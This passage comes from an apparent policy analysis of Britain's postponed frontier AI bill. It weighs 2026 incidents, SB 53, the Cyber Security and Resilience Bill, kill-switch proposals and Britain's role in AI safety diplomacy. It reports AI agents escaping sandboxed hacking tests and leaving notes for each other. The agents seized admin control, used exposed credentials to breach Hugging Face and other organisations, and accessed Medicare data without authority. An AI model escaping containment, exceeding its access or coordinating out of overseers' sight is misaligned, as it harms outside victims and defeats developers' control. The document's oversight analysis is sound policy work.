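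The events of autumn 2026 partly support each side. Trust between AISI and Anthropic did not get AISI access to the Mythos 5.1 model. But personal contact between ministers, executives and American officials restored access within weeks, and a legal dispute with the companies would probably have taken longer.

### AISI and the EU's AI Office

The EU is the nearest comparison, because the European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model. AISI had better access than the EU to Anthropic's original Mythos model, but the Commission could not yet enforce its powers at the time.

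September was a fairer test of legal powers, because by then the Commission could fine a developer that refused access. If Anthropic was right that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, the AI Office did not have it either. The EU's market is several times the size of Britain's and its maximum fines are large, so a British statute would probably not have succeeded where the EU's had not. The test is still imperfect, because Anthropic had not put the model on sale in Europe, there is no public record of the AI Office demanding it, and the office's powers were only a month old.

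AISI continued to do better than the EU's AI Office at testing models before release. In December it published detailed results on OpenAI's newest models, when the AI Office had yet to publish an evaluation of its own. This is partly because AISI has been testing models since 2023, but the AI Office's stronger powers had not made up for those three years of practice.

Once something had gone wrong, the AI Office was better placed than British ministers because it could follow up the companies' voluntary answers about their agents' attacks with formal requests, while ministers could only ask again. A British regulator with the power to make such requests, and with AISI's testers to check the answers, would have been better equipped than either the AI Office or AISI is now, though it would still have had to wait for Washington to release Mythos 5.1.

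## Whether the postponed bill would have changed the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents built by American companies broke into other organisations' computers, and a cyber attack took much of Britain's benefits system offline. These events count against the delay only if a law would have changed them. The fairest test is to suppose that Parliament passed the narrow bill in 2025 and it was in force by spring 2026.

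The bill had no duty to report incidents and no known power to halt a test. It could therefore have changed an incident only if AISI had found something in a model, probably shortly before the model's public release.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. It had switched off the usual safeguards and was running the agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) identifies one model as GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a safer form. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

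The agents reached the internet through a flaw in an internal store of software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to their test, got in with login details that users had left exposed, and found more flaws once inside. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. Within 13 hours of first taking over part of one server, they had administrator access to several groups of machines. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, thought the agent was mapping out what it could do and behaving fairly cautiously, according to Fortune (2026).

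Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the package store. By 26 May some had used the store to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents in the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. Staff took it offline, closed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

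Hugging Face, the victim, made the first known report to the authorities. It said on 16 July that it had gone to law enforcement, although it did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public on 21 July. It told the European Commission before the public, so the Commission can have had only about a day's private notice.

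A British law could have applied to OpenAI, which sells its products in Britain, but a duty tied to public release would not have covered the prototype. AISI could have tested GPT-5.6 Sol with or without a law. It would probably have found that the model was good at hacking, an ability OpenAI was already measuring. The main failure was in OpenAI's own network, which AISI would not have inspected when testing a model.

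A duty to report incidents, backed by a power to halt tests, looks more promising. A regulator that heard about the events of 5 July could have kept the tests closed until an independent reviewer had checked the repairs. Or it might have approved the restart, because nobody knew about the flaw that the agents used next. But OpenAI's incident-response managers did not realise in early July that the agents' message board existed or why it mattered, even though other staff had seen it. Having to write an account for a regulator would have given them a reason to ask those colleagues what they knew.

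### Anthropic's models and three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. According to Mondaq (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a company that helped with the tests had left the models connected to the internet. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* adds that the models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation.

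Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the faulty tests began in April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems. At least three months therefore passed between the first test and the public announcement, though Anthropic told the European Commission before it told the public.

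The narrow bill would have made very little difference. Anthropic was already giving AISI its Mythos models before release, which is roughly what the bill would have required. Two companies made a mistake in setting up a test, and AISI could not have found it by examining a model somewhere else. It would have been more useful to require someone to confirm that a test environment is sealed before a hacking test begins. That rule would have had to cover outside testing firms as well as developers.

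Earlier reporting by OpenAI might have helped Anthropic. Anthropic finished its review and went public nine days after OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI had reported its escaping agents in late May or June, and officials had warned other developers, Anthropic might have found its own error weeks sooner. Another possible warning came in May, when more than 2,000 malicious packages appeared on the software registry RubyGems. Researchers later attributed them to OpenAI's agents, according to TechRadar.

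### AISI's tests and the Australian portal

The incident that AISI reported in August, in which agents acted against real people outside their task, happened during the institute's own evaluation. AISI is a government body, so part of the government knew about the incident as soon as AISI's staff did. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving AISI as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

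The narrow bill placed duties on developers and would not have covered how AISI ran its tests. It might even have slightly increased the danger by giving AISI more models to test. AISI has studied how models stray outside their tasks or break the tasks' rules, which it calls "cheating". Its research suggests that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage, Mondaq reports. A law could address accidents in AISI's tests by requiring AISI to report them to another body. This is another reason to keep the regulator separate from AISI, since an AISI with enforcement powers would have been investigating itself.

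In June an OpenAI agent gained access to information it had no authority to see on the Australian government's Medicare portal. The public learned about it in September. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Kanishka Narayan cited the case in an October speech announcing that Britain would work out how to contain incidents involving agents and help the people affected.

A British law could again have covered OpenAI, but the victim was in Australia, so a duty limited to harm in Britain would not have applied. If OpenAI knew about the case in June, a duty covering incidents worldwide might have revealed it up to three months earlier. If OpenAI first found it when it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face attack, the gain would have been only weeks.

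### The Department for Work and Pensions

The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, was a different kind of incident because the suspects are human attackers using AI. The department detected it on the evening of 26 November and took its online services down around nine o'clock. It serves around 20 million people, who could not make new claims while the services were offline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Welfare and Pension Services Taken Offline Following Cyber Incident*.

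The Department for Work and Pensions announced the disruption the next day and confirmed a deliberate attack a day later, when several services were still down (The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026)). Regular payments continued. The department's *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* says that Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, is back online and that there is no evidence so far of lost customer data.

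Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the attackers had used AI tools, the Press Association reports. But nobody has publicly identified the attackers, the tools or the model. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warns against treating his remark as a completed forensic finding.

The National Cyber Security Centre had already seen a marked rise since September in attacks that combine AI models with ordinary hacking software. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the centre said the weaknesses they exploited were not new and the tools did not let attackers do anything that ordinary attackers could not.

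If the DWP's attackers used an older model, or one that anybody can download, a British duty to submit new models for testing would hardly have slowed them. If they used a recent model from a large developer, AISI's testers might have helped strengthen its safeguards, but they were already doing that voluntarily. Incident reporting would have added little, because the government was both the victim and the authority, and the National Cyber Security Centre was helping within a day.

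Better defences would probably have reduced this kind of harm more than a law on developers would. In his October speech Narayan said that frontier AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities in two government pilots. A central monitoring service had also cut the time departments took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune. The government needed money and staff for this work, but it could do it without a frontier AI law.

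### The five incidents compared

The confidence ratings below are judgements about the counterfactual. They are lower for wider powers, because those depend on details nobody drafted.

| Incident | Could a British law reach the developer? | Would the narrow bill have applied at that stage? | Would testing by AISI have helped? | Would reporting or a power to halt have helped? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
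| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes | No, OpenAI was testing internally | Probably not | Possibly, if OpenAI had reported the warnings by early July | High on the narrow bill, low on wider powers |
| Anthropic and three organisations | Yes | No, the fault was in a test | No | An earlier warning from OpenAI might have shortened it | High on the narrow bill, low on wider powers |
| AISI's own tests | Yes, but AISI ran the test | No | No | An independent regulator could have checked AISI's precautions | High on the narrow bill, moderate on wider powers |
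| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Yes | Unclear | Probably not | Reporting might have exposed it weeks or months sooner | Low |
| DWP | Unknown | Only if the attackers used a new model from a covered developer | Slightly at best | Hardly | Moderate |

In TechRadar, an executive at a data software company argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented the OpenAI or Anthropic incidents. This is a fair criticism of a power for ministers to use in a crisis, since no minister knew there was one. It is less convincing against a power to stop a particular test. OpenAI itself blocked the hacking test on 20 July and stopped all use of the prototype five days later, so stopping was possible, though it came a week too late.

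### What California's reporting duty did

For six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California's SB 53 had required developers to report critical safety incidents. But the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho. National Law Review's summary of how the law defines a critical safety incident helps explain why. A developer's loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and so does harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the law defines very narrowly.

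The closest fit was a clause about models that deceive their developer to get round safety controls, which agents that forge administrator credentials arguably do. However, the statute also requires the deception to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which gave the state a reason to exclude this case.

Even if the law had applied, its 15-day reporting deadline might not have helped. The table shows when a report would have been due, depending on which event started the reporting period. The New York column uses the 72-hour limit in the state's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force.

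| Event that starts the clock | Due under California's limit | Due under New York's limit |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: staff see agents reaching the internet | 10 June | 29 May |
| 27 June: an alert leads staff to the hacking test | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July: staff find agents in control of the package store | 20 July | 8 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |

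OpenAI told the public on 21 July, sooner after learning what had happened than either limit would have required. A reporting duty would have brought the news forward only if it covered near misses, meaning failures that have not yet hurt anybody outside the company. Under New York's limit, any of the first three events would then have led to a report before the break-in. Under California's, only the earliest would have, since 12 July fell in the middle of the attack.

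The amendment that OpenAI later proposed to California has the same weakness. According to Engadget, it would cover models in training or evaluation whose conduct could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That covers the attack on Hugging Face, but not the agents' compromises of OpenAI's own systems, which staff found on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal controls, and that protection might have done more good.

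SB 53 therefore did not speed up OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic reviewed its tests in response to OpenAI's announcement and then went public, and there is no sign that the California deadline hurried it. Ziosi and her colleagues say the state still has to make sure government receives enough information about serious incidents.

A British reporting duty written in 2024 might well have had the same gap. That year, Pho recalls, eight of California's members of Congress dismissed the concerns behind a stricter state bill as "hypothetical". Researchers had warned for years that AI systems might escape their tests, but Nathan Calvin of the campaign group EncodeAI told KQED that the Hugging Face attack was the first very big example. British officials could have foreseen the general danger, but it would have been much harder to foresee that the important thing to report was a set of notes in a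 package store.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On 29 November AISI wrote to Burnham about a risk that begins even earlier in development. He read two passages to MPs the next day, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript. AISI said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement.

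AISI said it believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the letter also said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The same report attributes to AISI the statement that self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in the transcript those are Burnham's words, and they are more confident than the passages he read out.

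Some outside evidence supports the acceleration. In a November study based on extensive access to Anthropic, METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, reports the objection that Anthropic had removed so much data from the public version that outsiders could not check the result properly. It also reports the objection that the improvement may owe more to Anthropic's rapidly growing spending on computing than to AI doing the research.

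The narrow bill would not have settled that dispute. AISI can learn what a model can do by examining the finished model, but it would need the company's internal records to find out how much of the research AI had done. Liam Byrne raised Anthropic's redactions with Burnham on 30 November. A law that gave officials the full evidence, under confidentiality rules, would be more useful here than one that gave them the next model a few weeks before its release.

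AISI's doubts about safety techniques also limit what any testing law can achieve. If nobody can show that the techniques will work on much more capable systems, a regulator cannot treat a good test result as proof that a model is safe. That is a reason to oversee models earlier, during training and internal use, but it makes it harder to specify what a company must do to satisfy the regulator.

### How much harm a law could have prevented

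A break-in at Hugging Face and a week of trouble for benefit claimants can't be measured on the same scale, so any overall figure is a rough judgement. Suppose the narrow bill had a 5 per cent chance of preventing the harm in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, 2 per cent in the Anthropic and DWP cases, and none in AISI's tests. If all five count equally, it would have prevented about 3 per cent of the harm on average. The example in the earlier test of whether to wait assumed 20 per cent.

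This probably understates the value of testing. AISI's testers had helped OpenAI repair safeguards against biological misuse, and lists of incidents leave out any attacks that such repairs prevented. But AISI did that work without a law, so the bill would deserve credit only for cases in which a company would otherwise have refused to cooperate.

The bill that the Commons business committee proposed in November would have covered much more of what went wrong, especially if it filled the gaps the committee found in incident reporting and internal testing. If such a law had a 30 per cent chance of preventing the Hugging Face attack, 20 per cent for each of the Anthropic and Medicare cases, 10 per cent for AISI's tests and 5 per cent for the DWP attack, the average would be 17 per cent. If the DWP attack counts for half of all the harm, because it affected the most people, the average falls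 to about 12 per cent, while the average for the narrow bill hardly changes.

A British order to stop a test would be hard to enforce in California. Even if the wider law had been introduced in early 2025, it would probably not have taken effect until a year after the attack on Hugging Face. The narrow bill could have been in force in time, but it did not cover the tests in which the agents escaped.

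Ministers could more realistically have added a short reporting duty to the narrow bill, an idea they already had from the Tony Blair Institute. This would not have needed a new regulator, because developers could have reported to AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. If the duty had also covered internal tests and near misses, British officials could have heard about OpenAI's escaping agents by the end of May.

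The King's Speech on 13 May left out an AI bill, the third postponement in a row after the one in February 2025. At the time, those agents had just begun leaving notes for one another, but ministers could not have known that. By the autumn, ministers knew about all the incidents except the attack on the DWP, and they could see that the law they had first planned needed to cover internal testing as well as release.

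## How quickly Parliament can act once it decides to

Postponing a law is much safer if the government can pass one quickly once the danger is clear. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill gives some idea of whether it can. It was already before Parliament in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and ministers proposed a clause on AI agents about three months later, which was fast by British standards. But the clause leaves much to later regulations, and the bill had still not become law at the start of December.

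### The cyber bill's progress

The King announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the 2018 security rules for essential services, in July 2024. The same speech promised requirements for AI developers, so the bill shows roughly how an ordinary bill from that speech progressed. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) reports that ministers introduced it on 12 November 2025, 16 months after the announcement.

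MPs held their first general debate on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 6 January 2026, and a committee examined it line by line in February. The session ended before MPs had finished. A bill normally dies at that point, but Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) reports that ministers carried this one over into the new session in May. MPs debated further changes on 16 June, and the bill was in the Lords the next day. By September it had reached report stage there, one of the last chances to amend it, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

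The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October. Peers accepted it, and MPs debated the bill again in late November. On 1 December ITPro still called it "upcoming".

Parliament first saw the bill's text more than halfway through the period since July 2024. Ministers also kept changing it. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* counts 64 government amendments and notes that the department that wrote the bill no longer exists.

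AI could have been in the bill much earlier. On 5 February Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman, proposed that companies reporting a cyber incident should say whether it involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system, even one they had stopped in time (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). On 14 July, a week before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, parliamentarians complained that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*, 2026).

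No minister publicly took up the idea of near misses until 12 October, when Narayan (2026) told Parliament in the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government was considering how companies could identify and report them. The amendment followed a week later, so drafting was clearly not the obstacle once ministers had decided to act.

### What the AI clause does

The clause is part of a law about essential services, so it covers only certain organisations. The existing rules apply to health, energy, drinking water, transport and digital infrastructure, and to online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. The bill adds companies that run other organisations' IT, firms that remotely control large amounts of household electricity use, and data centres of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if they serve only their owner (Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026) lists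 the thresholds). An AI developer with a large data centre in Britain would have to protect the building and its systems, but this duty would not extend to the safety of the model.

An incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent triggers the new power. The government can then gather information about what happened, according to *Cyber security*, an opinion article for LBC by Jack Miller. Miller, whose company HelmGuard found its own agents skipping required reviews, objects that a business cannot lose oversight it never had. In the November debate, Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of an incident the clause would capture, and he replied that he might have to write to her.

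Suppose a British hospital uses an agent built on an American model to manage appointments, and the agent deletes thousands of records. Under the bill's general rules, the hospital would have to notify its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The AI clause would let officials investigate how the agent got out of control. Miller says reporting would be voluntary if a backup system had stopped the deletion.

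That is a serious gap, because the early warnings at OpenAI were near misses of this kind. The clause might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face either, even though Miller says that attack is widely seen as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the bill. The agents escaped from a private test and attacked a foreign company, which is very different from a failure at a British hospital or power station.

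The clause also depends on rules that nobody has yet written. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. The same package of amendments would limit information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, Britain's intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Officials could therefore still warn American and EU authorities about a dangerous agent.

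### Sweeping powers or no obligations

Commentators disagree about how much the October changes would require of developers. In the UnHerd article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them test their own models and punish those that refuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the government's October plans for placing no obligation on developers.

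Both can be right, because Smith describes what ministers might eventually do with the clause, and the institute describes what developers have to do now. Smith explains that the bill could reach a foreign developer through its powers over "critical suppliers". If an energy company relies on an AI model, a regulator could designate the model's developer as critical, provided that disruption to its supply would significantly affect the economy or daily life. Regulations would then set the developer's duties. Being based abroad would not necessarily exempt it, since the bill's duties on data centres, for example, apply to foreign operators that provide their service in Britain, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

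The powers could reach a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic only after a regulator had designated it and ministers had made the rules. On the day the bill becomes law, neither company would have to give AISI a model. The powers are meant to keep British services running, so even if ministers used them fully, they would be an awkward basis for checking whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen. Smith gives a reasonable warning about how ministers might use the clause later, but the institute's criticism is the better guide to what the clause would do at first.

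Smith's complaint about scrutiny is stronger. The government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and she expected Parliament to have one real day to examine it. Ministers had said for two years that AI law needed careful thought, but they left very little time for it. Smith also worries that regulation will keep new models out of Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7 per cent.

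Ministers had taken a similarly broad power over chatbots in March 2026, through an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, defended its breadth by arguing that no stable technical line separates one kind of chatbot from another. De Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* that Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on online safety, replied that the amendment "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection". Her objection applies equally to the AI clause.

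Several peers tried to expand the cyber bill. Lord Tarassenko tabled amendments on statutory powers for AISI. An amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, on the UK Parliament's list for the Lords, refers to "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" for the institute. These proposals were much closer to Labour's original plan than the government's clause was, and they show that ministers had a suitable bill for that plan if they wanted to carry it out.

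### The emergency shutdown power

In spring 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, proposed letting a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. ControlAI and 11 MPs, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman, supported him, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises. Ministers would have given as much notice as possible, and the operator could have gone to the High Court.

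In early September Clement-Jones put a similar proposal to the Lords, arguing that the government lacked a clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown. The government rejected it on 11 September. Its spokesman said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). He added that companies were responsible for making their products safe.

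Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has often warned about AI, sympathised with the government. The Slovenian outlet Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports his view that one country's kill switch would be largely ineffective unless AI providers and the whole infrastructure cooperated. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the idea but said in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that Britain's dependence on foreign technology was the larger weakness. Civo would gain if customers moved to British suppliers, but he is right that a foreign provider can already cut Britain off.

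The government's answer convincingly shows that a British minister could not stop a model running in Texas, but Sobel's supporters did not claim that one could. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wanted the power for cases in which attackers were using British data centres or somebody was building superintelligence in Britain. The government's stated reasons did not address these cases, although neither is likely to be the main danger while most frontier training happens abroad.

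The bill may already contain part of this power. According to Hunton's summary, it lets a minister order regulated organisations to take proportionate steps against a cyber threat to national security, such as cutting off a high-risk part of a network. Since large data centres will be regulated, a minister could probably order one to isolate a dangerous system. An order to close the whole site is much less certain to count as proportionate, because hospitals and banks might be using the same building.

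The best argument for having such a power in advance is speed. OpenAI's agents had administrator access at Hugging Face within 13 hours, too little time to recall Parliament and pass a law. Officials would also need a plan for who gives the order and what happens next, and in October Narayan was still describing the "first steps" towards one.

Sobel also had his own bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, due for its second reading on Friday 13 November. It had not become law by 4 December and had little prospect of doing so. Ministers had said in September that they would not support a ban on superintelligence, and they control most of the Commons timetable. On the Fridays set aside for private members' bills, a single MP who shouts "object" can stop any bill the House has not had time to debate. Even if the bill had passed its second reading, it would still have needed to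 pass a committee, two more Commons stages and all its stages in the Lords.

### Slow laws and fast ones

The time from proposal to enforceable duty has varied widely for other laws. The Online Safety Act was among the slower ones, taking years to go from white paper to first duties, while Parliament has passed emergency laws in days.

| Law | Official proposal | Introduced | Became law | First main duties or powers |
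|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act | April 2019 | March 2022 | October 2023 | March 2025 |
| Automated Vehicles Act | January 2022 | November 2023 | May 2024 | Full system planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | July 2024 | November 2025 | Not by 4 December 2026 | Many need further regulations |
| Coronavirus Act | March 2020 | 19 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 |
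| Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act | April 2025 | 12 April 2025 | 12 April 2025 | 12 April 2025 |

The Tony Blair Institute recommended the Automated Vehicles Act as a model for AI. Parliament passed the Act in just over six months, but the government then expected to need about three more years to write the detailed rules for self-driving cars and set up the system for approving them. Leaving detail out of an Act makes it quicker to pass, but companies have nothing to comply with until the detail is written. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that many of that bill's main reforms also need secondary legislation to take effect.

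MPs approved the whole Coronavirus Bill in a day in March 2020, but that speed does not by itself show that Britain can safely wait to legislate on frontier AI. Officials had adapted the bill from a draft they prepared for an influenza pandemic, and its powers went mostly to existing bodies such as the police, the courts and the health service.

In April 2025 the Labour government recalled Parliament on a Saturday to stop the Chinese owner of British Steel from closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. By that evening ministers had the power to direct the company. That law had not appeared in any King's Speech, so the absence of an AI bill from the May 2026 speech did not legally prevent ministers from introducing one later in the session. Officials could physically enter the steelworks, but a law passed in a day would not put the most advanced AI models within their reach, because most are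 on American servers.

Laws passed very quickly are often poor. In July 2014 Parliament took four days to pass an Act requiring phone and internet companies to keep customers' data, and a year later the High Court ruled parts of it unlawful. A rushed AI law could easily have a similar fault, since courts have barely begun to consider what "control" of an AI agent means.

An emergency Act is therefore a reasonable backup for the narrow bill, if a draft already exists. Within a week, Parliament could require the largest developers to give AISI access, and AISI would know how to use it. An emergency Act would be a bad way to create the regulator that the Commons business committee wants, because nobody can recruit and train hundreds of specialists in a week.

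### When duties could apply

The dates below are this reference's own estimates for the narrow bill. They assume three months between the Act passing and its first duty taking effect, since AISI already has the staff to test models. The faster column allows six months in Parliament, roughly what the Automated Vehicles Act took. The slower column allows 13 months. The cyber bill had been in Parliament for nearly that long by early December 2026 and still wasn't law, so the slower dates could slip further.

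| When ministers introduce the bill | First duty, faster | First duty, slower |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025, as the Tony Blair Institute advised | November 2025 | June 2026 |
| November 2025, alongside the cyber bill | August 2026 | March 2027 |
| January 2027, without waiting for a new session | October 2027 | May 2028 |
| November 2027, in the next session | August 2028 | March 2029 |

Starting in 2024 would not have guaranteed a law in time for the incidents of 2026. If officials had prepared the AI bill as slowly as the cyber bill, AISI would have had no new rights when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and might still have none. But one of the Guardian's sources claimed that a text was ready before Christmas 2024. If it was, the duty could have been in force by June 2026 even on the slower timetable.

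An AI bill that was still going through Parliament in the summer of 2026 would have been useful too. Ministers could have responded to the attacks by amending a bill about AI developers, instead of having to fit AI agents into the cyber bill, which was about hospitals, power companies and data centres.

Waiting for the next session also brings the timetable close to an election, which must be held by August 2029. On the slower timetable, a bill introduced in November 2027 would become law in December 2028, and the duty would take effect about five months before the last possible polling day. Any bill still in Parliament when the election is called either passes in a few hurried days or fails. The business committee's larger bill might pass in time, but most of the work of setting up its regulator would be left to the next government, which could decide not to do it.

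## What delay did to Britain's claim to lead on AI safety

Ministers now want an international agreement on AI safeguards before they introduce a dedicated law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This will work only if other governments are willing to follow a country that has not yet legislated. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and prime ministers have claimed a leading role ever since.

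Outsiders can judge a country's claim to lead on AI safety by whether other governments rely on its experts, come to its meetings or copy its rules, and whether developers change their plans because of what its officials tell them. Britain has done much better on some of these measures than on others, and the lack of a frontier AI law explains only part of the difference.

### Expertise that others rely on

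AISI is the best evidence for Britain's claim. The Associated Press (2026) reports that its budget is about $80 million a year, roughly eight times its American counterpart's. The comparison slightly overstates Britain's advantage, because American officials can also call on national laboratories and intelligence agencies. AISI is also tiny beside the companies it tests. Its budget is less than 1 per cent of the roughly $9 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025. The Prime Minister's Office says the latest Budget put another £500 million into AI security, but the money also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

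People outside Britain use AISI's work. The American non-profit METR runs its tests on Inspect, free software that AISI wrote. AISI also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley.

Other governments have asked for more of this help. In October 2026 Canada and Britain renewed an agreement that combines Canadian research with British testing expertise (text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, 2026). Norway agreed in November to exchange testing methods with AISI, but the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations. Canada and Norway both singled out testing as an area for cooperation, although joint statements are always polite.

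Critics thought Britain had weakened the institute in February 2025 by replacing "Safety" with "Security" in its name. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was deeply concerned that its new remit left out bias in AI systems. The change narrowed what the institute studies but doesn't seem to have put off other governments. That December the international network of AI institutes, whose ten members include the United States and the EU, made Britain its coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* also announced that the network was dropping "Safety" from its own name.

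Delaying the law did little visible damage to this expertise. AISI acquired its staff, budget and reputation without a statute.

### Who calls the meetings

At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of AI. Later hosts moved the summits' focus away from safety. Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, points out that the "AI Safety Summit" had become the "AI Action Summit" by February 2025, when President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment. India called its meeting a year later the "AI Impact Summit". Britain could hardly have prevented this shift by passing a law.

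The autumn of 2026 is a better test, because safety was again at the top of the agenda and other governments took the initiative. Canada's AI minister convened like-minded colleagues on 18 September. Three days later the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which 22 leaders endorsed. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they wanted testing before deployment to be mandatory and independent evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents and to consider a new institution under the United Nations.

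Britain did not sign. France, Japan and India did not sign either, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). But Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called Britain "noticeably absent".

On 9 November Macron brought together eight other heads of state or government, the American treasury secretary and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Andy Burnham joined the call and offered AISI's expertise (*PM call with President Macron of France* (2026)). The meeting produced the "Paris call for AI safety and security", in which developers promised to accept independent evaluation and set up ways to shut their systems down. Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and ten AI companies signed at the launch, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on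 AI safety and security*. Britain was again missing, although the signatories intend to base their common evaluation method partly on the work of the network that Britain coordinates (ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026)).

The government was cautious because Burnham's team wanted to promote cooperation but feared that signing formal agreements at that stage would alienate the White House, according to a person familiar with its thinking. The person was cited in a September report that the Armenian site mitk.am published in translation. In the same report Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who represents Britain in United Nations work on AI, worried that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain out if they could.

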